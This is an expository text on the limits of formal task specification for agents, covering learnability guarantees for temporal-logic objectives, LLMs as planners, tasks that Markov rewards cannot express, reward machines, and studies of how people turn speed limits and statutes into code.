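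The argument uses two environments that an agent can't easily tell apart. In an office version, Dana's door has two identical buttons. Each press of the correct button opens the door with probability *p*, and each press of the wrong one locks it permanently with probability *p*. Otherwise nothing happens. A robot that keeps pressing the correct button will eventually get in with probability 1, and one that keeps pressing the wrong button never will.

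Suppose the robot may practise 1,000 times and *p* is one in a million. There is a 99.9% chance that nothing happens during practice, so the robot can only guess. A million practice presses would help with this door but not with one where *p* is one in a trillion. Since the robot doesn't know *p*, no fixed amount of practice is enough for every door.

Discounted reward avoids this problem, but only because it gives so little value to getting in late. If the open door earns 10 points and *γ* is 0.9, even the right button is worth only about 0.0001 points when *p* is one in a million. A wrong guess therefore loses almost no reward, and the guarantee still holds.

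There are several ways to get a guarantee back:

- The designer can set a deadline in the formula itself. With steps of one minute and fifteen minutes left, "delivered now, or after one step, or after two, and so on up to fifteen" is learnable. The formula ◇(*delivered* ∧ *before-ten*) is not covered, because nothing in it establishes that ten o'clock ever comes.
- The designer can assume something about the environment. If *p* is known to be at least 0.01, then 500 presses produce a useful observation with a probability of over 99%. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) does this more generally. The number of samples it needs depends on how long a finite run must be to match the recurring behaviour of an infinite one, which could be extremely long for Dana's door.
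- The designer can change the objective to one that a long enough finite run settles approximately, as discounted reward does. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a general condition for this.

Many systems translate an LTL formula into rewards with adjustable parameters. According to the 2023 paper on computably continuous objectives, the best policy for those rewards matches the best policy for the formula only as the parameters approach a limit they never reach. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, writes that methods with optimality guarantees have been impractical because it is unclear how to set the parameters and learning takes too many samples.

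### What every guarantee assumes

An optimality guarantee applies to the task in the office only if the model is right, the states contain enough information, and the specification matches the intended task.

An inexact model can still lead to the optimal choice. The coffee MDP assumes that 80% of corridor attempts succeed. If the true rate is 60%, the corridor is worth 9.38 points, which is less than the solver computed but still more than the detour's 9. The corridor remains the optimal choice as long as the true rate is above about 47%. At 40%, the corridor is worth only 8.70, so the detour is better, although the solver's proof is still valid for the model that assumes 80%.

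The description of a single task can also contain errors. Pereira and colleagues found such an error in a set of competition problems in which robots paint floor tiles. The starting state listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it, so a second robot could have moved onto the same tile. A planner could have returned a provably optimal plan that no real pair of robots could carry out. Their program found the error because it checks each task against the assumptions of its proofs before searching.

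If the states leave out something relevant, the proof that memory is useless fails. For example, if the person with the ladder blocks the corridor for an hour, the robot may keep trying it the whole time, while a policy that remembered the first failure would switch to the detour.

Only the user can judge whether the specification matches the intended task, and a better proof of optimality does not make a match more likely.

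### Language models as planners

Large language models can now write plans directly from a PDDL description. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared them with classical planners on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains. Any working plan counted, however long. The planners had up to 30 minutes per task, and the language models had one attempt without tools. A second test replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner. The table includes results from a 2026 revision.

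| | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The best language model solved slightly more tasks than the best planner but used far more computing power. A few years earlier, language models had failed at simple tasks. The lead varied by domain: Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 sandwich-making tasks, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 36 of 45 lift tasks, all of which the planners solved.

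The language models' plans are not guaranteed to work, so Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a separate program, VAL, and counted only those it accepted. VAL checks whether a plan works but not whether it is the shortest. When Gemini stacks blocks, for example, it often puts every block on the table and then builds the goal from scratch. To take the top block off a tower of five, that method needs 14 actions when two are enough.

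In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied the length of plans produced by their company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro. They chose block-stacking tasks for which a formula gives the length of the shortest plan. Without the formula, nobody could have told from Gemini's plans alone which were shortest. A* with a standard admissible heuristic solved none of the tasks within 60 seconds, while Gemini found shortest plans for some very large ones. In one of the main sets of tasks, Gemini solved about 58% but found a shortest plan for only 21%, and for only 10% in a harder version of the set, although the paper's abstract describes the results as near-perfect.

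A language model can instead write part of a solver, together with a proof that another program checks. Pereira and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write estimates for A* in 13 domains and prove each one admissible in Lean, a programming language with a small, trusted proof checker. The model succeeded in all 13, taking about 70 minutes and $17 per domain. With these estimates, A* solved 348 of the 1,170 tasks optimally, compared with Scorpion's 272. The guarantee of optimality comes from the checked proof, so it doesn't depend on how capable the model is. It covers only tasks that meet the proof's assumptions, and the program rejected three of the 1,170 because they did not.

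Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, used the same model to write programs that solve every task in a domain, with proofs for 12 of 13 domains. These proofs guarantee a working plan but not a short one. In one domain, a worker collects spanners on the way to a gate and uses them to tighten nuts there, and each spanner can tighten only one nut. Picking up every spanner always works, but with ten spanners and two nuts it wastes eight actions. The proof is still correct because the theorem doesn't limit the plan's length.

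## Which tasks can a reward function or a temporal formula not express?

A designer may know exactly what they want and still be unable to express it as a reward function or temporal formula. If they use one anyway, the solver returns a policy that is provably optimal for a different task. Many of the limits of reward functions come from requiring them to be Markov. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current step, so it can't make the best choice now depend on what the agent did earlier.

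Abel and colleagues define a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They prove that, for each definition, there is a task and an environment for which no Markov reward function expresses the task. A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all earn the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy earns less.

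### Policies whose values are tied together

Suppose a robot makes two deliveries every morning, first to Dana and then to Sam, and can take the corridor or the detour for each. People work along both routes, so the designer wants the robot to use each route exactly once to share the disturbance fairly. The state records only which delivery the robot is making, so a reward function consists of four numbers: *D*₁ and *D*₂ for taking the corridor or the detour to Dana, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ for taking them to Sam (after any discount).

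| To Dana | To Sam | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | detour | yes | *D*₁ + *S*₂ |
| detour | corridor | yes | *D*₂ + *S*₁ |
| corridor | corridor | no | *D*₁ + *S*₁ |
| detour | detour | no | *D*₂ + *S*₂ |

Whatever the four numbers are, the returns of the two acceptable policies add up to *D*₁ + *D*₂ + *S*₁ + *S*₂, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If the acceptable policies each return 10, the returns of the unacceptable policies also add up to 20, so at least one of them must return 10 or more.

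This is an office version of the main example in Abel and colleagues' paper, in which an agent with two actions must take a different one in each of two states. They report that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't let a reward function express this task.

Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If the agent may start on any square, and "always left" and "always up" are both optimal, then left and up are both optimal moves on every square. An agent that goes left on one square and up on the next is therefore also optimal, although it breaks the rule.

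A looser definition of success makes some tasks expressible. Suppose the designer accepts everything except taking the corridor twice. No reward function can give the three acceptable policies equal returns and the fourth a lower one, because the same sum forces all four to be equal. But if the acceptable policies may earn different amounts, one point for each detour is enough. The robot then earns 2, 1 or 1 for acceptable mornings and 0 for the unacceptable one. However, a robot that maximises this reward always takes the detour twice, although the designer was equally happy with taking it once.

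Some tasks that no reward function can express don't matter to a designer who only cares about what actually happens. For example, suppose two policies differ only in what a robot would do in the basement, and the robot never goes there under either policy. Both policies always earn the same reward, so no reward function can favour one of them.

### Testing whether a reward function exists

A computer can check whether a task has a suitable reward function. To calculate a policy's expected return, multiply the reward for each action in each state by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action there, then add the results. The policy and the environment determine these numbers, so only the rewards are unknown. The requirement that one policy have a higher expected return than another is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming, a standard method,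 can check whether any rewards satisfy all these inequalities.

The program looks for rewards that give every acceptable policy the same return *V* and every other policy at most *V* − *ε*, with *ε* as large as possible. If *ε* is above zero, the rewards form a suitable reward function. In the two-delivery example, the returns of the unacceptable policies would sum to at most 2*V* − 2*ε*, but they must sum to 2*V*. So *ε* can't be above zero, and no suitable reward function exists.

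The number of policies could make this impractical, since even four states and three actions allow 81. Abel and colleagues prove that the program only has to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in exactly one state. With four states and three actions, each acceptable policy has at most eight such neighbours. This is enough because an agent can always reach an optimal policy by improving its action in one state at a time. If the best policy were unacceptable, an agent starting from an acceptable policy would have to pass through a neighbour to reach it, but the inequalities make every neighbour worse.

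The test runs in polynomial time if rewards can be any numbers, but a version that allows only a few fixed values is NP-hard. To run the test, the designer also needs to know the transition probabilities, which an agent in a new office usually has to learn.

To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. They tested 200 tasks for each setting while varying six features, such as the number of actions and the discount factor. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward function. Expressible tasks became rarer as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. The problem therefore extends beyond a few contrived examples, but the experiment doesn't measure how often it affects tasks people want done, because people don't choose tasks at random.

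They also tried the method on the grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways on 35% of moves. They counted only two very cautious policies as acceptable, both of which steer in a safe direction next to the fire and rely on slips to make progress. The program found a reward function for these policies. The usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour, so a natural reward function may not express the task even when another one does.

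### A reward function for every building

A general-purpose agent may need different reward functions for the same task in different environments. Abel and colleagues prove this with two environments in which the same actions have opposite effects.

A robot rides a lift that runs between two floors and has buttons A and B. Its task is to press A on floor 1 and B on floor 2. In one building, A keeps the lift where it is and B sends it to the other floor. Doing the task there keeps the robot on floor 1, so the designer can reward it for being on that floor. In another building, the buttons are swapped, so the task keeps the robot on floor 2 and the designer has to reward it for being there instead. No reward that depends only on the floor works in both buildings.

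This example no longer applies if the designer can reward actions, because one point for each correct button press works in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for rewards that depend on actions, but their proof doesn't cover such rewards. They also show that a program can combine the inequalities from several environments and search for one reward function that works in all of them. This requires a list of the environments, which the designer of a general-purpose agent doesn't have.

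### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising an expected sum of rewards covers everything we mean by goals. Bowling and colleagues work out exactly what a person's preferences must be like for this to be true. They start from preferences about what happens, including gambles over what happens, so the unused basement can't cause trouble. The first four conditions are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

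- *Completeness*: given any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Someone may be unable to compare a late coffee with a disturbed colleague, and still be unable to when the late coffee comes with a free biscuit. An indifferent person would take the biscuit.
- *Transitivity*: preferences don't go round in a circle. Someone breaks this axiom if they prefer hot late coffee to lukewarm punctual coffee, lukewarm punctual coffee to tea, and tea to hot late coffee.
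- *Continuity*: if *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*. Someone who prefers coffee to no coffee, but would give it up to avoid any chance of scalding a colleague, however small, breaks this axiom.
- *Independence*: if *A* is better than *B*, then a gamble between *A* and *C* is better than the same gamble between *B* and *C*.

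A limit on average disturbance violates the independence axiom. In the constrained MDP, the detour was better than always taking the corridor, because always taking the corridor exceeded the limit. Independence implies that the detour should also be better than any random choice between the two routes, but the best policy was to choose between them at random.

If the four axioms hold, there is a *utility function*, which assigns each history a number such that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The designer can then define the reward for each step as the change that step makes to the utility so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but each may depend on everything that has happened since the start.

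A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*. Under this axiom, the utility of a step *t* followed by a history *h* has the form:

*u*(*t*, *h*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*) *u*(*h*)

The step can add a fixed amount and can make everything afterwards matter less, but it can't reverse a preference between two futures. The two-delivery task breaks this axiom. If the agent takes the corridor to Dana, the designer wants it to take the detour to Sam, but if it takes the detour to Dana, the designer wants it to take the corridor to Sam. A person who wants their second drink to be different from their first also breaks the axiom.

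The discount *γ*(*t*) in this formula may differ from step to step, while a standard MDP uses the same *γ* throughout. Some goals therefore satisfy all five axioms but don't fit a standard MDP.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add progressively stronger axioms to the classic four:

- *Memorylessness*: the past never changes which of two futures is better. Each step then needs a reward and a multiplier for all later rewards. The two-delivery task breaks this axiom too.
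- *Additivity*: the past doesn't change how much better one future is, either. Rewards can then simply be added up. Suppose Dana always prefers hot coffee to cold, but cares half as much once her meeting has been cancelled. This preference is memoryless but not additive.
- *Path-obliviousness*: only the starting and final states matter. Chess fits, but gymnastics doesn't, because the judges score the whole routine. "Don't disturb anyone" doesn't fit either.

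One objection is that people's choices often violate the classic axioms, as psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people pursue a goal is separate from what the goal is. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't help a designer who asks the office staff what they want and gets answers that rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

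### Several aims, risk and possibility

The axioms are abstract, so it can be hard to tell whether a particular task breaks one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine three kinds of task directly. They count a task as expressible only if some reward function ranks all policies correctly. It is easier to make a single policy the best one. If the policy picks one action per state, this can be done by giving the agent a point whenever it follows that policy. They use the stricter test because learning agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to favour the better of two imperfect ones.

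A single reward function cannot express some tasks with several aims. Suppose Dana and Sam both want coffee, but the robot can serve only one of them each morning. The designer wants whoever is served less often to have the highest possible chance of coffee. Always serving Dana gives Sam a 0% chance, while tossing a coin gives each of them 50%, so the coin is best. But as with the mixture of routes, tossing a coin earns the average of the rewards for always serving Dana and always serving Sam, so no choice of rewards makes it better than both. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward function can express a task with several aims only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of them. This rules out the "help the worst-off" approach of fuzzy constraints, except in trivial cases.

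A Markov reward cannot, in general, express risk aversion, such as preferring a certain 5 points to a 50% chance of 11, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. For a single choice, the designer can count the 11 as 8. This doesn't work for a total built up over many steps, because whether a gamble is worthwhile can depend on how many points the agent already has. Skalse and Abate prove that with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward reproduces any of the standard formulas for risk aversion across all conceivable sequences of events. A reward built for a particular environment may still work there, but designing it requires detailed knowledge of that environment, and it may fail in another.

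Bowling and colleagues give a small example in which accounting for risk can require memory. An agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses another 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what it received always gives a total of exactly 1. If the designer subtracts more than 2 points from the average for each unit of variance, choosing the opposite is better, but the agent can do this only if it remembers the first number.

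*Possibility.* A robot told to "always be able to get back to the kitchen" doesn't have to go back, but it must never lose the option. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal* because they concern what could happen, not just what does. In one building, the designer could penalise the robot for going through a fire door that locks behind it, but in another building different doors lock. An ordinary reward function can express a modal task in any single environment, but no single reward function can express it in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on the environment. Rewarding actions doesn't help here, unlike in the lift example.

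LTL can't express this instruction either, because an LTL formula only describes what happens in a single run. Suppose the robot goes through a door that locks behind it and then waits there all day. It might have done exactly the same if the door had stayed unlocked, but then it could have left. Computation tree logic, a related language, can describe the different ways a run could continue, so it can express "from every state the robot reaches, some route leads back to the kitchen".

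### Giving the agent a memory

Many of these failures disappear if the designer adds information to the state. In the two-delivery task, the state can include the route the robot took to Dana, and the robot can earn a point for taking the other route to Sam. Both acceptable policies then earn 1 and the others earn 0. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest this kind of repair for preferences that depend on the past. The state shouldn't include the whole history, though, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

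A *reward machine*, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps only the part of the past that affects the reward. It works like the automata that Quint and colleagues used to forbid sequences of actions, except that each change of state determines which reward function applies. For "always move in the same direction", six machine states are enough:

1. The machine begins in the state "start".
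2. The agent's first move takes it to "left", "right", "up" or "down".
3. While the agent keeps moving in that direction, the machine stays where it is and pays one point per step.
4. Any other move takes it to "broken", where it stays and pays nothing.

All four acceptable policies now earn the same reward, and turning always loses points. But a reward machine has finite memory, so it can't check that the robot has returned as many cups as it took if that number has no upper limit. Memory also doesn't help with the fair coin toss, whose value is still the average of the values of serving Dana and serving Sam.

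A program can build a machine of this kind from an LTL formula. For "disturb no one up to and including the delivery", the machine needs three states: still going, succeeded and failed. The program runs the machine alongside the MDP and gives one point of reward when the robot succeeds. Without discounting, the expected reward equals the probability that the robot satisfies the formula.

Discounting can change the robot's choice. Suppose the corridor satisfies the formula in one step with probability 0.8, and otherwise the robot disturbs someone and fails. The detour takes four steps but always succeeds, so it is better under the formula. With *γ* = 0.9, the detour is worth only 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so the robot takes the corridor. With *γ* = 0.99, the robot takes the detour, but it would still choose the corridor over a safe route of 30 steps, which would be worth about 0.75. For any *γ* below 1,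 a long enough safe route is worth less than a short risky one.

In 2017, Michael Littman, Ufuk Topcu and colleagues proposed *geometric linear temporal logic* (GLTL), which builds this effect into the meaning of the formula. Each requirement has a fixed chance of expiring at every step, say 1%. "Eventually delivered" then means that the robot delivers the coffee before the requirement expires. A delivery at step 30 has a 0.99²⁹ chance (about 75%) of being in time, and a discount factor of 0.99 would multiply its reward by the same number. "Always" means "until the requirement expires", which takes 100 steps on average. A program can turn a GLTL formula into a finite machine with rewards, and an agent can learn to approximately satisfy the formula in finite time.

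However, GLTL weakens "never". Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of disturbing someone at every step, forever. It is certain to disturb someone eventually, so under ordinary LTL its probability of satisfying "never disturb anyone" is 0, the same as for a robot that disturbs people constantly. Under GLTL with a 1% chance of expiry at each step, the probability is about 91%. This makes GLTL more useful for comparing two imperfect robots, but it does not express the requirement of a designer who means "never". The designer also has to choose the expiry rate, and different rates can favour different policies.

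### Comparing 17 formalisms

No single extension of Markov rewards can express every task. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms for specifying tasks. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs, considering only policies that depend on the current state alone.

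| Formalism | How it scores a policy | A ranking it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | expected discounted sum | using each route exactly once is best |
| Reward machine | the same, with a finite memory | no chance of ever disturbing anyone is best, and any chance per step, however small, is equally bad |
| LTL | probability that the formula is true | hot coffee is better than lukewarm, and lukewarm is better than none, when nothing is random |
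| Limit-average reward | average reward per step in the long run | a punctual first delivery is better than a late one, when everything afterwards is the same |
| Any score for a whole run | expected score | at least a 50% chance of success is good enough, and more is no better |

The reward machine fails because a tiny change in a policy changes its expected discounted reward only slightly. If every policy with some chance of disturbing people gets the same score, a policy with no chance of disturbing them must get that score too. The LTL formula fails because, without randomness, every policy either satisfies it or doesn't, so it can sort policies into only two groups.

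Reward machines, LTL and limit-average rewards can each express something the other two can't. The same is true of two further formalisms, one that also scores how an agent spreads its choices among actions and one that applies a formula to the expected return. The most expressive option is to list the complete ranking of policies, which covers every task by definition but is far too long to write down. Some powerful formalisms use several reward functions together, but to reach their full power they may need one for every combination of state, action and next state. With four states and three actions, that is 48 reward functions.

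Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism can express every task the others can and also be straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They prove how the formalisms compare in expressive power, but only suspect that the most expressive ones are too hard to optimise in general.

In the office example, a designer who prefers hot coffee to lukewarm coffee, and lukewarm coffee to none, needs more than one LTL formula. If the designer also won't accept any risk of disturbing people in return for better coffee, the preference violates the continuity axiom, so no reward function or reward machine can express it exactly in every office. The designer could use a formula for the disturbance and a reward for the coffee, but would then have to decide what the robot should do when every route carries some risk of disturbing people.

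## Why do people turn the same instruction into different formal rules?

People writing a formal rule have to answer questions that the instruction leaves open, and they answer them differently. Suppose two designers both know linear temporal logic (LTL) and want the office robot to do what the speaker asked. One requires the coffee to arrive before ten o'clock, and the other requires it before Dana's meeting starts. The two formulas give the same result on most mornings, but if the meeting moves to 9:30, a delivery at 9:45 satisfies only the first. LTL can express both requirements, so a more expressive language wouldn't have prevented the disagreement.

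### What an instruction leaves open

An instruction is *ambiguous* if it has several definite readings. "Before her ten o'clock meeting" has at least the two above. "Don't disturb anyone" also has two, depending on whether "anyone" includes Dana, who may have to stop typing to take the cup. Ambiguity is fairly easy to repair once someone notices it, because the designer can list the readings, write a formula for each and ask the speaker to choose.

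*Open texture* is harder to fix. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term in his 1945 paper *Verifiability* for the possibility that a case will arise that a word's meaning doesn't settle. One of his examples is a creature that seems to be a cat but later grows gigantic. People who use the word "cat" every day have no rule for whether this is still a cat, because they have never needed one. A longer definition would cover this creature, but the words in that definition would have open texture too.

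H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers cars, but Hart asked about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He held that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases, in which someone has to decide. "Disturb" has a large penumbra. A colleague might enjoy watching the robot go by and lose five minutes of work, or be glad of the interruption because the robot woke him up just before his own meeting. ("Hot" raises the separate problem of vagueness, since coffee cools through a range of doubtful temperatures.)

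Lon Fuller objected to Hart in 1958 that it can be unclear whether a rule applies even in core cases, where its words plainly fit. He imagined veterans who want to put a military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial in a park where vehicles are banned. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it seems unlikely that whoever banned vehicles wanted to keep out memorials.

Like McCarthy and Hayes's telephone call, the truck also illustrates the *qualification problem*, which is that nobody can list all the exceptions to a rule. *Circumscription*, McCarthy's 1980 paper on reasoning with exceptions, gives the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding such conditions until the rule is almost impossible to use, and anyone can still think of another.

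"Don't disturb anyone" has exceptions of this kind. Shouting "fire" certainly disturbs people, so the meaning of "disturb" is not in doubt, but the robot should still shout if the kitchen is burning. *Defeasible* logics let a designer write an exception as a separate rule and state which rule is stronger:

- *r*: making a delivery ⇒ don't disturb anyone
- *s*: there is a fire ⇒ raise the alarm, even if it disturbs people
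- *s* > *r*

When both rules apply, *s* wins. But someone still has to think of each exception, and two designers will think of different ones.

People also rely on a shared background they never mention. The speaker didn't specify that the coffee should be in a cup, that the cup should be upright or that Dana should be able to reach it. Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people understand each other through skills and everyday practices, most of which they have never put into words. In his view, writing down more facts wouldn't be enough, because a rule has to be interpreted in each situation. If that takes another rule, the second rule needs interpreting too. People avoid this regress because at some point they just know what to do.

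A general-purpose agent may need any part of the human background, but a machine with one job seems to need only some of it. The designer of a coffee robot, for example, has to know about cups and desks but can ignore weddings and sarcasm.

### One speed limit and 52 programs

Programmers can turn even a speed limit into different rules, although it only compares one number with another. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, a sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. The results ranged from no tickets to one ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

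The programmers disagreed about what counts as one offence and whether to tolerate small excesses. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every second on a road with a limit of 50. The car travels at 52 for 20 seconds, at 49 for one second, and at 52 for another 10 seconds. Here are four programs that someone could defend:

| Rule | Tickets |
|---|---|
| one ticket for each reading above the limit | 30 |
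| one ticket for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| the same, but ignoring dips of less than five seconds | 1 |
| no ticket unless the car exceeds the limit by more than 5 | 0 |

A police officer with a speed gun takes only a few readings, so the officer never has to choose between the first three rules. Whoever wrote the speed limit had no reason to decide how many offences to count in 30 consecutive readings.

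Summaries of the experiment often leave out that the programmers, computer science students with two weeks for the assignment, didn't all get the same instructions. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and gave others a written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. Part of the spread in tickets may therefore come from the different assignments, so the spread probably overstates how differently people read a single instruction.

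Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, they said no. One said she would, but only if she could build in a way to exempt herself. The data also showed that a car can exceed the limit on hilly roads even with cruise control set to exactly the limit, and the strictest programs would fine the driver for this.

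Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, conclude that some inefficiency in enforcement is worth keeping, because legislators assumed, without saying so, that officials would use discretion and be lenient. Someone who asks a colleague not to disturb anyone similarly expects him to use his judgement about a quiet "excuse me" in the corridor, so she doesn't explicitly allow it.

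### A bankruptcy statute in fifteen versions

The programmers in the speeding experiment had no legal training. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training would solve the problem. Fifteen teams each had up to five hours to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a program that asks people about their debts and predicts whether bankruptcy would cancel them. Five teams had one computer scientist, four had two, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student.

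The excerpt covers debts from fraud, family support payments such as child support, and certain student debts. Bankruptcy doesn't cancel the first two, and it cancels the student debts only if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt has to be considered separately, so this part of the task had a right answer. But courts don't all use the same test for undue hardship, and both of the main tests leave judges some discretion.

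Only two of the fifteen programs handled the three kinds of debt correctly. Several teams thought that people could get rid of debts from fraud by taking out a student loan. Others thought that anyone who had ever paid child support was barred from bankruptcy. Their programs stopped asking questions when a user reported owing child support, so a user who also had student loans would learn nothing about those loans.

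Of the two correct programs, one came from the six teams with a law student and the other from the nine teams without one. These numbers are too small to compare success rates, but there is no sign that legal knowledge was enough. The law students usually understood the statute, but mistakes tended to arise when they explained it to their partners, often in an outline or a flowchart that didn't cover people with several debts. The computer scientists treated this document as the authority on what to build, although some misunderstood it or departed from it. In one team, a law student pointed out that the program skipped a question, but the partner replied that any problem must be in the written questions, and they left the program unchanged.

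In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student had the computer scientist explain what each file did, and they returned to the meaning of the statute several times. In the end, the law student wrote the instructions in a form close to program code.

"Undue hardship" produced a different pattern:

| Treatment of "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only | With a law student |
|---|---|---|
| left it out, so that no student debt could be cancelled | 1 | 0 |
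| asked users whether it applied to them | 6 | 0 |
| took a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| made the courts' tests stricter and more exact | 0 | 5 |
| sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

None of the nine teams of computer scientists recognised the phrase as legally ambiguous, while all six mixed teams did. But five of the mixed teams then replaced it with something a computer could check more easily. Many of the law students, for instance, turned a "minimal" standard of living into the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who live above it. The change makes the rule clearer but harsher. A designer might do the same to the coffee instruction by replacing "don't disturb anyone" with "never make a sound above 40 decibels". Noise is easy to measure, but this rule forbids a polite knock and allows the robot to park silently in front of someone's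 screen.

The participants didn't notice their mistakes. One computer scientist said, "Maybe I'm missing something, but this seems very simple." Of the 19 computer scientists, 15 would have let court clerks use their program to decide real cases. None of the six law students would have, though four would have put theirs on a website as advice.

Escher and colleagues caution that companies with large budgets and years of experience may do better than students in one afternoon. Still, the study separates two easily confused causes of disagreement, ambiguity and error. The teams had to choose a meaning for "undue hardship" because the term has no single exact one, but 13 teams also got the structure of the three debts wrong, even though its meaning is settled.

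### Agreeing on the words first

In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia each translated the same sections of the country's Copyright Act into a defeasible logic. They had to define basic terms, such as "the purpose is research", and then combine them into if-then rules. In the first week they worked without contact. At the start of the second, they met online for two hours to agree on the key terms, then translated other sections separately.

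The organisers measured how many terms and rules the coders had in common, first in the original files and then after cleaning up differences in naming, grammar and structure:

| | Shared terms | Shared rules |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 4.27% | 0% |
| Week 1, cleaned up | 39.62% | 16.85% |
| Week 2, after the meeting | 57.64% | 1.01% |
| Week 2, cleaned up | 84.86% | 38.72% |

Much of the original disagreement was about spelling and style, since cleaning up the first week's files raises agreement on terms from 4.27% to about 40% (second row). The meeting therefore probably explains only part of the rise to 57.64%. The sections also differed between the two weeks, and there were only three coders. The last row is more informative because it shows that the coders shared fewer than two in five rules even with nearly the same vocabulary and tidy files.

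This figure probably understates their agreement, because it comes from comparing the rules' text rather than their results. "If A or B, then C" has the same effect as the two rules "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", but a program that compares text may count the two versions as different.

Other differences do change the legal meaning. The Act allows certain uses of a work for "research or study". One coder made this a single condition, and another separated research from study, as an Australian court had done. The Act also lists matters that someone "shall" consider when judging whether a use is fair. One of the three coders wrote these as ordinary conditions, which drops the duty to consider them. For phrases such as "sufficient acknowledgment", the coders left a note that a person would have to interpret the words. This avoids encoding a wrong rule, but the program can't reach a decision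 until someone interprets them.

### A law with rules for every minute

Legislators can also try to settle everything themselves. European lorries carry a tachograph, a device that records when the driver drives, works or rests. Drivers must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, and EU law even specifies how the device classifies each minute. A minute between two minutes of driving counts as driving. Any other minute counts as whichever activity lasted longest without interruption in it.

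In *To Drive or Not to Drive* (2021), Ana de Almeida Borges, Joost Joosten and colleagues show that under these rules, one of two nearly identical journeys can be legal and the other illegal. Suppose a lorry in a traffic jam moves for the first 31 seconds of every minute and stands still for the other 29. Every minute counts as driving, so the driver must take a break after four and a half hours. If the lorry instead moves for 29 seconds and stands still for 31, the tachograph records no driving.

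Two programmers who follow these rules correctly should get the same record, so the exact wording removes a source of disagreement, but it doesn't make the result sensible. The paper also finds that some of the requirements would need LTL formulas too large to be practical, if LTL can express them at all. A programmer who simplifies them to get a usable formula again makes a choice the legislators didn't make.

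### How far the comparison with law goes

Laws should in some ways be easier to formalize than everyday instructions. Legislators spend months on a text, define many of its terms and leave records of their aims, and courts publish decisions on what the words mean. A request for coffee comes with none of this. If people can't agree on how to program a speed limit, they probably won't agree on how to program "don't disturb anyone".

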